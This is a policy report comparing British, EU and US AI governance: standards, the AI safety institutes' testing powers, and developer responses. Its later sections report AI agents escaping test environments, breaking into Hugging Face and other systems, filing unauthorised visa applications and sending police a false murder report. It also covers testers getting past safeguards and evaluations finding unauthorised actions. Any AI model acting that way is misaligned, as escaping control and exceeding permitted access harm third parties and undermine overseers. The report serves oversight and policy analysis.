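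The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the UK's national standards body. It is independent of government and stayed in CEN and CENELEC after Britain left the EU, so British experts can help write standards for the EU AI Act, even though the Act doesn't apply in the UK. BSI also sells the finished EU standard as BS EN 18286. It says the standard provides "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", which is too broad because the presumption covers only Article 17 and has no effect in British law. The standard is still useful to British companies that export to the EU.

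The AI Standards Hub, which opened in 2022, helps people find and understand standards and take part in writing them, but it doesn't write standards itself. BSI runs it with the National Physical Laboratory and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

British governments have also tried to build a market for AI assurance, meaning services that test, audit or certify AI systems for their makers or buyers. In November 2024 the government estimated that 524 firms in Britain sold these services and together contributed about £1 billion to the economy. A plan published in September 2025 proposed professional standards for the people who do this work and an £11 million innovation fund.

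The difficulty is a lack of demand for AI audits. Companies pay for financial audits largely because the law requires them, but no British law requires an AI audit. Careful buyers may still insist on one, and insurers might too. But if the seller chooses and pays the auditor, it has a reason to prefer a lenient one, and buyers will find it hard to tell good auditors from bad. EU rules won't fully make up for the lack of demand, because the AI Act lets providers of recruitment software assess their own compliance.

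### International standards

The main international committee on AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies. A country can join the committee as a participating member, which votes on drafts, or as an observer. BSI represents Britain. The American National Standards Institute, a private body, represents the US and runs the committee's secretariat. The EU has no seat, so its member states take part separately. An agreement with ISO lets CEN, a European standards body, adopt international standards as European ones.

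SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes an AI management system, which includes a policy on AI, risk assessments, internal audits and regular improvements. A company can hire an outside body to certify that it complies with the standard, which it can't do with the NIST framework.

The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the two management systems. In ISO's management standards, risk generally means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights. Recruitment software that wrongly rejects a few hundred applicants harms them, but it may pose little risk to its seller if none of them finds out.

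BSI (2026) found that ISO/IEC 42001 has nothing that matches the requirements in Article 17 of the EU AI Act on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. The standard does cover data management, but through controls that companies can choose not to apply. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore helps a company towards EU compliance but leaves several gaps.

### Is participation a fair measure of leadership?

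In AGILE, Zeng and colleagues count participating membership of the SC 42 committee as one of two indicators of international involvement. Membership therefore makes up 1/56 of the total score (1/4 × 1/7 × 1/2), one and a half times the 1/84 given to a comprehensive AI law.

That is hard to justify, because a participating member might write a large part of a standard or do little more than vote. Membership also doesn't show whether anyone in the country uses the finished standard. European countries belong to SC 42, but the Commission found SC 42's main standard unsuitable for European law.

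Influence over drafting would be a better measure. A compiler could count who leads working groups, who proposes new standards, and whose proposals survive into the final text. The first two are feasible, but the third is difficult when experts work by consensus in private. It is also unclear which country should get the credit. A large American company with a German subsidiary can usually send experts through the German standards body. JTC 21's internal platform lists only the body that appointed each expert, so these experts would count towards Germany's influence even though they work for an American company.

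Even an accurate measure of influence would capture only one meaning of governance leadership. A country could use its influence to keep standards weak. The US Government Accountability Office's proposal to rank nations by their influence over AI standards makes sense for judging competitiveness, but a high US rank would not show that Americans were better protected.

### One incident under three systems

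Suppose that in January 2028 the recruitment company discovers that an update has been unlawfully rejecting disabled applicants in Britain, the EU and the US.

| | What the standard or framework asks for | What AI-specific law adds |
|---|---|---|
| EU | EN 18286: a procedure for reporting serious incidents | A report to the national authority, normally within 15 days |
| US | NIST: track the incident, document the response and tell those affected | No federal duty to report |
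| UK | ISO/IEC 42001, if the company uses it: a plan for telling users | Nothing |

In the EU, following EN 18286 can give a company a presumption that its reporting procedure is adequate. Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires the company to send the report, so a company with an excellent procedure still breaks the law if it never sends one.

In the US, an employer's contract could fill part of the gap by requiring the seller to report faults to the employer within, say, three days, but no authority would find out. California's incident-reporting rules don't help, because they cover only frontier developers. Discrimination law applies in all three places, but a rejected applicant who never learns that the software was at fault is unlikely to use it.

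The British company could meet every requirement of its chosen standard without telling a regulator. Reporting matters because an authority that hears from several companies can notice a common fault that each company would treat as a problem only it had.

### Do companies control the drafting?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of European AI standards. It argues that these standards have legal effects and can affect fundamental rights, so the public should know who writes them. It wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make meeting minutes public.

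The Commission replied in February 2026 that the work needs technical expertise from industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. An association for small businesses leads the working group for the standards on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. According to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, 17 partner or liaison organisations can also comment on drafts.

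The survey is weak evidence of balance. Only participants and a few officials can open the platform that holds its results, and the Commission told the campaigners that it had no documents showing experts' affiliations. "Independent" experts could include consultants with corporate clients. A headcount also doesn't measure how much time people can spend, and a large company can pay several specialists to attend meetings for years. ANEC, the European consumer group on standards, receives an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU to cover every subject from toys to AI. The Commission's evaluation found that long processes and the cost of taking part make it difficult for such groups to contribute.

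The Commission has a good argument against one proposed remedy, applying the rules for its own expert groups. Those rules require members to have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. Another proposal, publishing the experts' names and employers, wouldn't exclude anybody. The Commission objects to it mainly because of the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards, but it is difficult to see how publishing that list would reduce their sales.

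Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, accepted in April 2026 that the Commission had clarified its role, but she still saw important problems with transparency. She asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November she called on the Commission to act (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules, but the Commission pays for some of their work and already requires a report every six months on who takes part. It could probably make publishing participants' affiliations a condition of its next grant or request.

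## How do their AI safety institutes compare?

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced AI models, but it can't force a company to give it access to one. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses, but it is still hiring technical staff and doesn't seem to have published a model evaluation yet. The American centre has testing agreements with five leading developers. Its mandate has moved from safety towards standards and national security, and in June 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments.

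### Three bodies with different jobs

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to reflect a focus on AI's risks to national security, according to the *Performance report* of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute describes itself as a research organisation inside DSIT. No act of Parliament set it up, so ministers could change its aims without new legislation.

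The American body also began in 2023 as a safety institute, under President Biden. It belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Its main role stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Like the British institute, it has no law establishing it, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June 2026 that Congress had never formally authorised it.

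The AI Office, which opened in 2024, is a regulator within the European Commission and gets its powers from the AI Act. Only one of its six units, the AI Safety unit, does work much like that of the other two bodies. Comparing the whole Office with the British institute would therefore exaggerate the EU's capacity to test models.

| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Science and technology department | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
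| Law behind it | None of its own | None of its own | AI Act |
| Size | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Over 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit |
| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements with five developers | No routine early testing |
| If a company refuses | No power to compel it | No power to compel it | Can demand information and access, and fine the company |
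| Testing so far | More than 30 models | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | No published evaluation |

All three have to promote AI or answer to people who do. In November 2025, DSIT set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million in funding, several times the UK institute's annual budget. The AI Office has a unit for "Excellence in AI and Robotics". The American centre's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

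That task is hard to combine with neutral testing. If the centre publicly reported that an American model was dangerous, it could give foreign governments a reason to regulate the model.

### Money and staff

The American centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that this is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. The comparison probably understates American spending on tests, because experts from other agencies can join the centre's evaluations and the security agencies now run their own.

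An institute's budget affects what its tests can find, because an AI agent that fails at a task with a small amount of computing power may succeed with more. In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber risks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An underfunded institute could therefore run a test properly and still give people false reassurance.

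Salaries are another difficulty. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told Congress that the people who can test these models could easily earn more at a private company. He suggested that experts could come into government for limited "tours of duty".

Congress may give the American centre more money. In the summer of 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would make the centre permanent and authorise $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Even if it passes, Congress will have to provide the money separately.

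The AI Office has struggled to fill some of the posts it created. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff and had recruited specialists from Google and the British institute, but Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* later put the total at more than 140, with about 40 in the safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

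The two units that enforce the AI Act have 71 staff in total, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 111, well below the 160 that Pour Demain recommended by 2030. One of the two units deals with AI regulation more generally.

### Access before release

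A test is most useful before a model comes out, when the developer can still delay the release or add safeguards. The timing matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

In May 2026 the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let officials test models before and after release, including in classified settings. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

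Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The public version of a model may refuse to explain how to make a chemical weapon, so testing it shows how well the refusals work but not what the model could do without them. Testers with both versions can find out how hard it is to get past the safeguards and how much harm the model could do if someone did.

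The British institute also relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in September 2026 that engaging closely with the American, British and other safety institutes would become more important as models improve. But most frontier developers are American, so British access also depends on American policy. The US government has kept its framework for testing new models secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the framework might prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to most of the leading models, even if their developers are willing to share them.

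The AI Office has no comparable programme of early tests and depends mostly on written information. It receives reports under the Code of Practice. According to Forkast, it has also sent formal questions since August 2026 to more than 30 model providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The questions cover safety, security, copyright and transparency. Reading a company's answers is a weaker check than testing its model, but it can help the Office decide which models to test.

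### The American centre loses ground to the security agencies

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second route for testing American models. Officials develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order gives NIST only a consulting role and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

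About a week later, White House officials told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI argued for keeping the centre strong.

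The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026, days after Collin Burns was appointed director, the White House asked him to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, and the director of NIST took over as acting head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics will now affect the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

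The administration doesn't seem to have settled on what the centre is for. NIST still lists evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks among the centre's tasks. But Kratsios told Congress that standards are "the focus that they should have", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

The centre has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system improves someone's ability to do a task such as planning an attack. Neither publication assesses the safety of an American model.

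The results of the security agencies' tests are even less visible. The White House finished its testing framework by early August but had not released it in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model attacks a power grid could help an attacker. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the government could still publish the level of ability that triggers a review, just as it has long published technical thresholds in export rules while keeping its own tests classified.

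### What the evaluations have found

The British institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of tests in areas such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It found that safeguards were improving, but testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*. Protection also varied between companies. A safeguard that can be defeated is still an improvement if defeating it takes a skilled tester several days rather than minutes.

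In 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack in three of ten attempts. One success is enough to show that the model can complete such an attack, but ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

In August 2026 the institute reported that AI systems took actions nobody had authorized in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. The same calculation gives a range of about 4% to 15%. These results come from the institute's own tests, and the rate in ordinary use may be very different.

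Evaluators can miss such behaviour if they check only whether an agent finished its task. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way. A tester has to examine every step to notice the mistake. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

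The American centre's best-known public reports are about Chinese models. It compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones in 2025, and in April 2026 it estimated DeepSeek's lag at eight months. These comparisons help the centre with its task of tracking international competition, but a model that is eight months behind can still be dangerous. The focus on China may have a practical cause as well as a political one, since the centre doesn't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2.

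### What happens if a company refuses

If a developer refused to allow outside testing of its next model before release, the British institute could ask again or ask ministers to apply pressure, but it could not compel the company. After release, the institute could test the public version, but not a version without safeguards. It would also learn of any danger only after users had the model.

The American centre would be in the same position, although the rest of the federal government has stronger ways to pressure companies. De Mooy says that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in the summer of 2026, and that companies have probably calculated that resisting the government would hurt them more than complying. If she is right, the American rules are formally voluntary, but companies are under pressure to follow them. That pressure comes from the White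 House and the security agencies, so it doesn't give the civilian centre any power of its own, and officials could use it for reasons unrelated to safety.

The AI Office could use its legal powers, but perhaps not while the model was still in testing. Once the model was on the EU market, the Office would be the only one of the three with a legal right to inspect its internals.

### Does reliance on goodwill weaken the findings?

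Critics argue that an evaluator who depends on a company's permission can't be a strong check on it. The company can limit what testers see or give them too little time. An institute that wants to test the next model also has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that letting developers police their own models weakens independent checks. According to the same report, developers can limit the access of the private evaluation firms they hire, or stop using them. Under voluntary agreements, developers can do the same to government testers.

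NIST responds that voluntary agreements work. They give officials models without safeguards, let both sides share information, and lead companies to improve their products. A legal demand might achieve less, because a reluctant company could hand over only what the law required and not help officials use it. The British institute has also reported weaknesses in every system it tested, which an evaluator captured by the companies would not be expected to do.

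The objection is much stronger against reassuring results than against alarming ones. If a model carries out a cyberattack in a test, it has that ability, however limited the testers' access was. If the testers find nothing, the model may be harmless, or they may have had too little time, too little computing power or the wrong version. The British report on Mythos Preview therefore deserves more weight than a clean result from the same institute would.

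A purely voluntary system may also end up examining the safer developers most closely, because a careful company has less to fear from an evaluation than a careless one. The American agreements cover five of the largest developers, which limits the problem for now, but it would get worse if a company left after a bad result.

An institute could have legal powers and still cooperate with companies, as the AI Office does when it talks to them before using its powers. Britain could similarly give its institute a legal right of access, to be used rarely.

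### The international network

In November 2024 the UK, the US, the EU and seven other governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety", as the British and American institutes' new names do, and describes the network's technical work more narrowly. Members have run joint tests of models, including tests in several languages and tests of models acting as agents.

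In February 2026 the network published a consensus on automated evaluations, in which software sets a model tasks and marks the results. Agreement on such methods matters because two institutes can test the same model without making a mistake and still report very different numbers. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts, one institute might report 30%. Another might give the model ten attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any succeeds. It would report about 97%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

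The World Internet Conference also recommends that countries coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence. Shared methods aren't enough for this, because other members can't check a result without access to the same model. If American rules stopped companies from sharing unreleased models abroad, the network could agree on how to test them but would have to wait for their release to run the tests.

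### Which institute is the best?

In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT calls its institute "the leading government capability in the world" for research on AI safety and security. DSIT is assessing its own work, but the public evidence mostly supports the claim. The institute has about eight times the American centre's budget and has published more about what frontier models can do.

It is harder to tell which institute has the best access, because outsiders see too little of the American centre's work. The British total of more than 30 models can't be compared directly with the American total of more than 40 evaluations, since several evaluations could be of the same model. The American centre's access may be at least as good as Britain's, because it can test in classified settings and has formal agreements with most of the leading developers.

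If the best institute is the one that could stop a dangerous release, the AI Office has the strongest claim, because its findings can lead to an order to withdraw a model. But it needs enough technical staff to produce findings that would hold up in court. Britain's institute could discover that a model was dangerous but would have no authority to act.

Indices that record only whether an institute exists can't show how institutes differ or change. The *Global Index for AI Safety* listed both the British and the American institutes in February 2025. Since then the American one has changed its name twice, lost two directors and largely stopped publishing assessments, but it would score the same on such an index.

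A better index would record what share of the year's frontier models an institute tested before release, how many days it had to test them, whether it received versions without safeguards, and how much it published. Institutes could disclose the first three without revealing dangerous details. Index makers would still have to interpret the data carefully, because an institute with a high share could have tested many models quickly and learned little about each.

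## Have these arrangements changed what AI developers do?

Governments have changed what AI developers publish and how soon they tell officials about accidents. It is much harder to show that governments have changed how developers train and test models. The biggest changes in 2026 were pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on their own work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems.

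### Do companies under stricter rules get better grades?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) grades eight companies on 35 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. Eight outside experts then give each company letter grades from A to F. The experts choose how to weight the indicators within a domain, so one might give most weight to tests for dangerous abilities and another to rewards for people who report flaws. The institute turns the letters into numbers (an A is 4 and an F is 0), averages the experts' grades for each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

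The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) adds Mistral AI and two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use. It has seven graders.

| Home | Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| US | OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| US | Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| US | xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| UK (American parent) | Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
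| China | Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| China | Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| China | DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| EU | Mistral AI | Not graded | 0.33 |

In the summer edition, the four American companies average 1.73 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. The EU has the strictest law for model developers, but its strongest developer comes last, a contrast the institute calls "European dissonance". Scores seem to depend less on where a company is based than on the company itself. The American scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a wider gap than between any two places' averages.

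This is weak evidence against strict rules, because the index includes only one company from the EU and one from the UK. Mistral is also much smaller than OpenAI or Google, and the AI Act's heaviest duties may not apply to its models. A bigger problem is that most of these companies sell in all three markets. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same duties in Europe as a European company with similar models, so there is no group of comparable developers outside European law.

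The graders also knew about the rules, because their evidence sheets for the summer edition summarised the relevant parts of the EU's Code of Practice, American state laws and Chinese regulation. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the regulations they work under. If graders give companies credit for being regulated, their grades are a poor test of whether regulation works.

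Following the same companies over time is more useful. California's SB 53 took effect between the two editions, which collected evidence up to November 2025 and June 2026. Of the eight companies in both, only Meta improved. Some of the declines are tiny. OpenAI, for example, fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points. The new indicators and the change of graders could easily explain a drop that small, and perhaps some larger changes.

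Still, there is no sign of a general improvement after SB 53. Grades for safety frameworks, the domain closest to the law's main requirement, rose for Anthropic and Meta, stayed the same for OpenAI, and fell for Google DeepMind and xAI. The index can't yet show the effect of the Commission's power to fine developers, because that power began two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

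### More documents, weaker promises

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The three Chinese companies had published none, and the institute told Mistral to publish a full one. Law is the most likely cause of the timing, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. But it can't be the only cause, since leading developers had already promised such frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024.

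The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as voluntary safety commitments eroding before governments have built a lasting alternative. SB 53 may have contributed, because it lets California penalise a company for breaking a published promise. But competition is the more likely reason, because some companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

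Publicity seems to have affected what companies disclose. Five companies answered the survey for the winter index. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) calls this a win for transparency. The institute advised Meta, which had not answered, to take part next time and to sign the EU's Code. Meta answered the next survey but still had not signed the Code by September 2026. Signing the Code is a much larger commitment than answering a questionnaire. xAI, which had answered the winter survey, did not answer the summer one.

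The US government has affected releases more directly. The June 2026 export control order against Anthropic, for example, came within days of Claude Fable 5's release. DW, a German broadcaster, reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Neither the order nor the request relied on a law written for frontier AI. Officials don't have to publish their test results, so outsiders can't tell whether testing prompted these decisions or officials had already decided.

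### When AI agents broke out of tests

Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, lists four other platforms that the agents breached. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests.

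| Made public | What had happened | Who noticed | Who was told | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face told law enforcement. OpenAI told the European Commission before going public | Disputed under the AI Act; none under SB 53, according to California |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems, starting in April | Apparently Anthropic | European Commission, before the public | Disputed under the AI Act |
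| Late September | OpenAI's models unexpectedly used US government websites | Apparently OpenAI | The public | Unclear |
| Early October | An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Claude also sent police a false report of a murder | Anthropic, in late September | US State Department, then the public | No stated penalty |

The incidents varied in seriousness. OpenAI said that its models read only public information on US government sites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and did not compromise them (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Some news reports still describe all the government cases as hacks. The visa applications also came through a public form, and officials processed none of them.

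Slow detection is more worrying than slow reporting, because a 15-day or 72-hour legal reporting deadline doesn't help if the countdown starts only when the developer notices the incident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face caught the attack without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Anthropic took at least four months to find the first visa application.

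### Did the law make them report?

Commission officials said that both companies told them about the July disclosures before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Act is the most likely reason. The Commission was about to gain the power to fine developers, and both companies had signed the Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines. They may also have wanted good relations with the regulator, though they could have ignored it more easily if it had no powers.

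Whether the Act required them to report depends on its disputed exemption for models still in testing. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably covers the attack. DIGITAL SME notes in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. The exemption is therefore hard to apply to Sol, but it could still cover the second model in the attack if OpenAI had not yet released it.

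California's law, SB 53, had less effect, even though it was written specifically for these developers. State officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. They must also report some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls (National Law Review, 2026, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says California should have adopted his earlier, broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

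In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security. This would address the detection problem directly. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls the request a "surprising 180", because OpenAI had opposed Californian AI legislation in 2024. The bad publicity from Hugging Face is the most plausible explanation for the timing. OpenAI may also prefer a rule that imposes the same costs on its competitors.

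### What governments did next

According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, in two sets. In one, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

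In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, reported that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Binding questions should produce more information than voluntary disclosure did, but they don't show that either company has changed its tests.

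In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies for possible harm to consumers. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the FTC took its first steps before OpenAI's July disclosure, so the Hugging Face attack can't have prompted the inquiry, though it may have made the inquiry more urgent. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the attack in September.

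CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC sent both companies legal demands for documents on 14 October. The same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly breaking consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Neither the American nor the European investigation seems to have led to a penalty yet.

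Consumer law does not fit these incidents well. The FTC can act if a company misled customers about its safeguards, but Hugging Face was the victim of an attack rather than a misled customer. Criminal law is also hard to apply, because hacking offences usually require someone to have intended the break-in. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

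After Anthropic's October disclosures, the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's new body for coordinating AI policy, said that reporting incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional". TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* notes that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. Companies that depend on the administration's goodwill may comply anyway. Anthropic had told the State Department before the statement, however, so the statement doesn't explain that disclosure.

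Britain had no AI-specific power to demand an explanation from either company. The AI Security Institute's tests for unauthorised actions may help developers improve their safeguards, but the tests don't require them to.

OpenAI's models also broke into government sites in Australia, according to TVN24. Bot Mutiny's list of OpenAI incidents includes access to a Medicare portal, apparently the site of Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia has no frontier developer, so the training and testing that led to the incident took place outside its control. Its officials can investigate what happened to their own systems, but they will probably depend on the company or foreign regulators to learn why. The EU has no frontier developer either, but it has a law that covers foreign companies and a market large enough that they don't want to lose access.

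### Pauses and pledges

OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered the reinforcement learning used to prepare models for release, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After another agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models. It also delayed the launch of a new model over safety concerns, the Associated Press reports in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

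Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Stopping outside evaluations also removes a check on the developer.

Company policy under public pressure most likely caused the pauses. The pauses followed specific failures, and no AI law seems to have required them. A company also has its own reasons to stop when its agents escape, since they could damage its systems or expose it to lawsuits. But the Commission's new powers and the FTC inquiry may have contributed. The main events all happened between mid-July and late September, so their timing doesn't show which of these causes led to the pauses.

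Publicity probably explains why OpenAI published so much about the attack. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other AI executives demanded more details within days of OpenAI's first disclosure. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. A month later, OpenAI published a technical report and METR published its own investigation. Regulators might have obtained the same facts, but would not necessarily have published them.

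In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could fill a gap left by pre-release tests by watching models during training and internal testing, which is when the July incidents happened.

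This pledge also seems to have originated with the companies. They made it more than two weeks before the White House Accord, which includes external auditors, so the accord can't have prompted it unless they knew about it in advance. They may have hoped to avoid stricter rules, or to bring competitors under the same constraints. Amodei's stated reason, that AI could soon coordinate large numbers of agents across the internet, is also plausible after what happened at Hugging Face.

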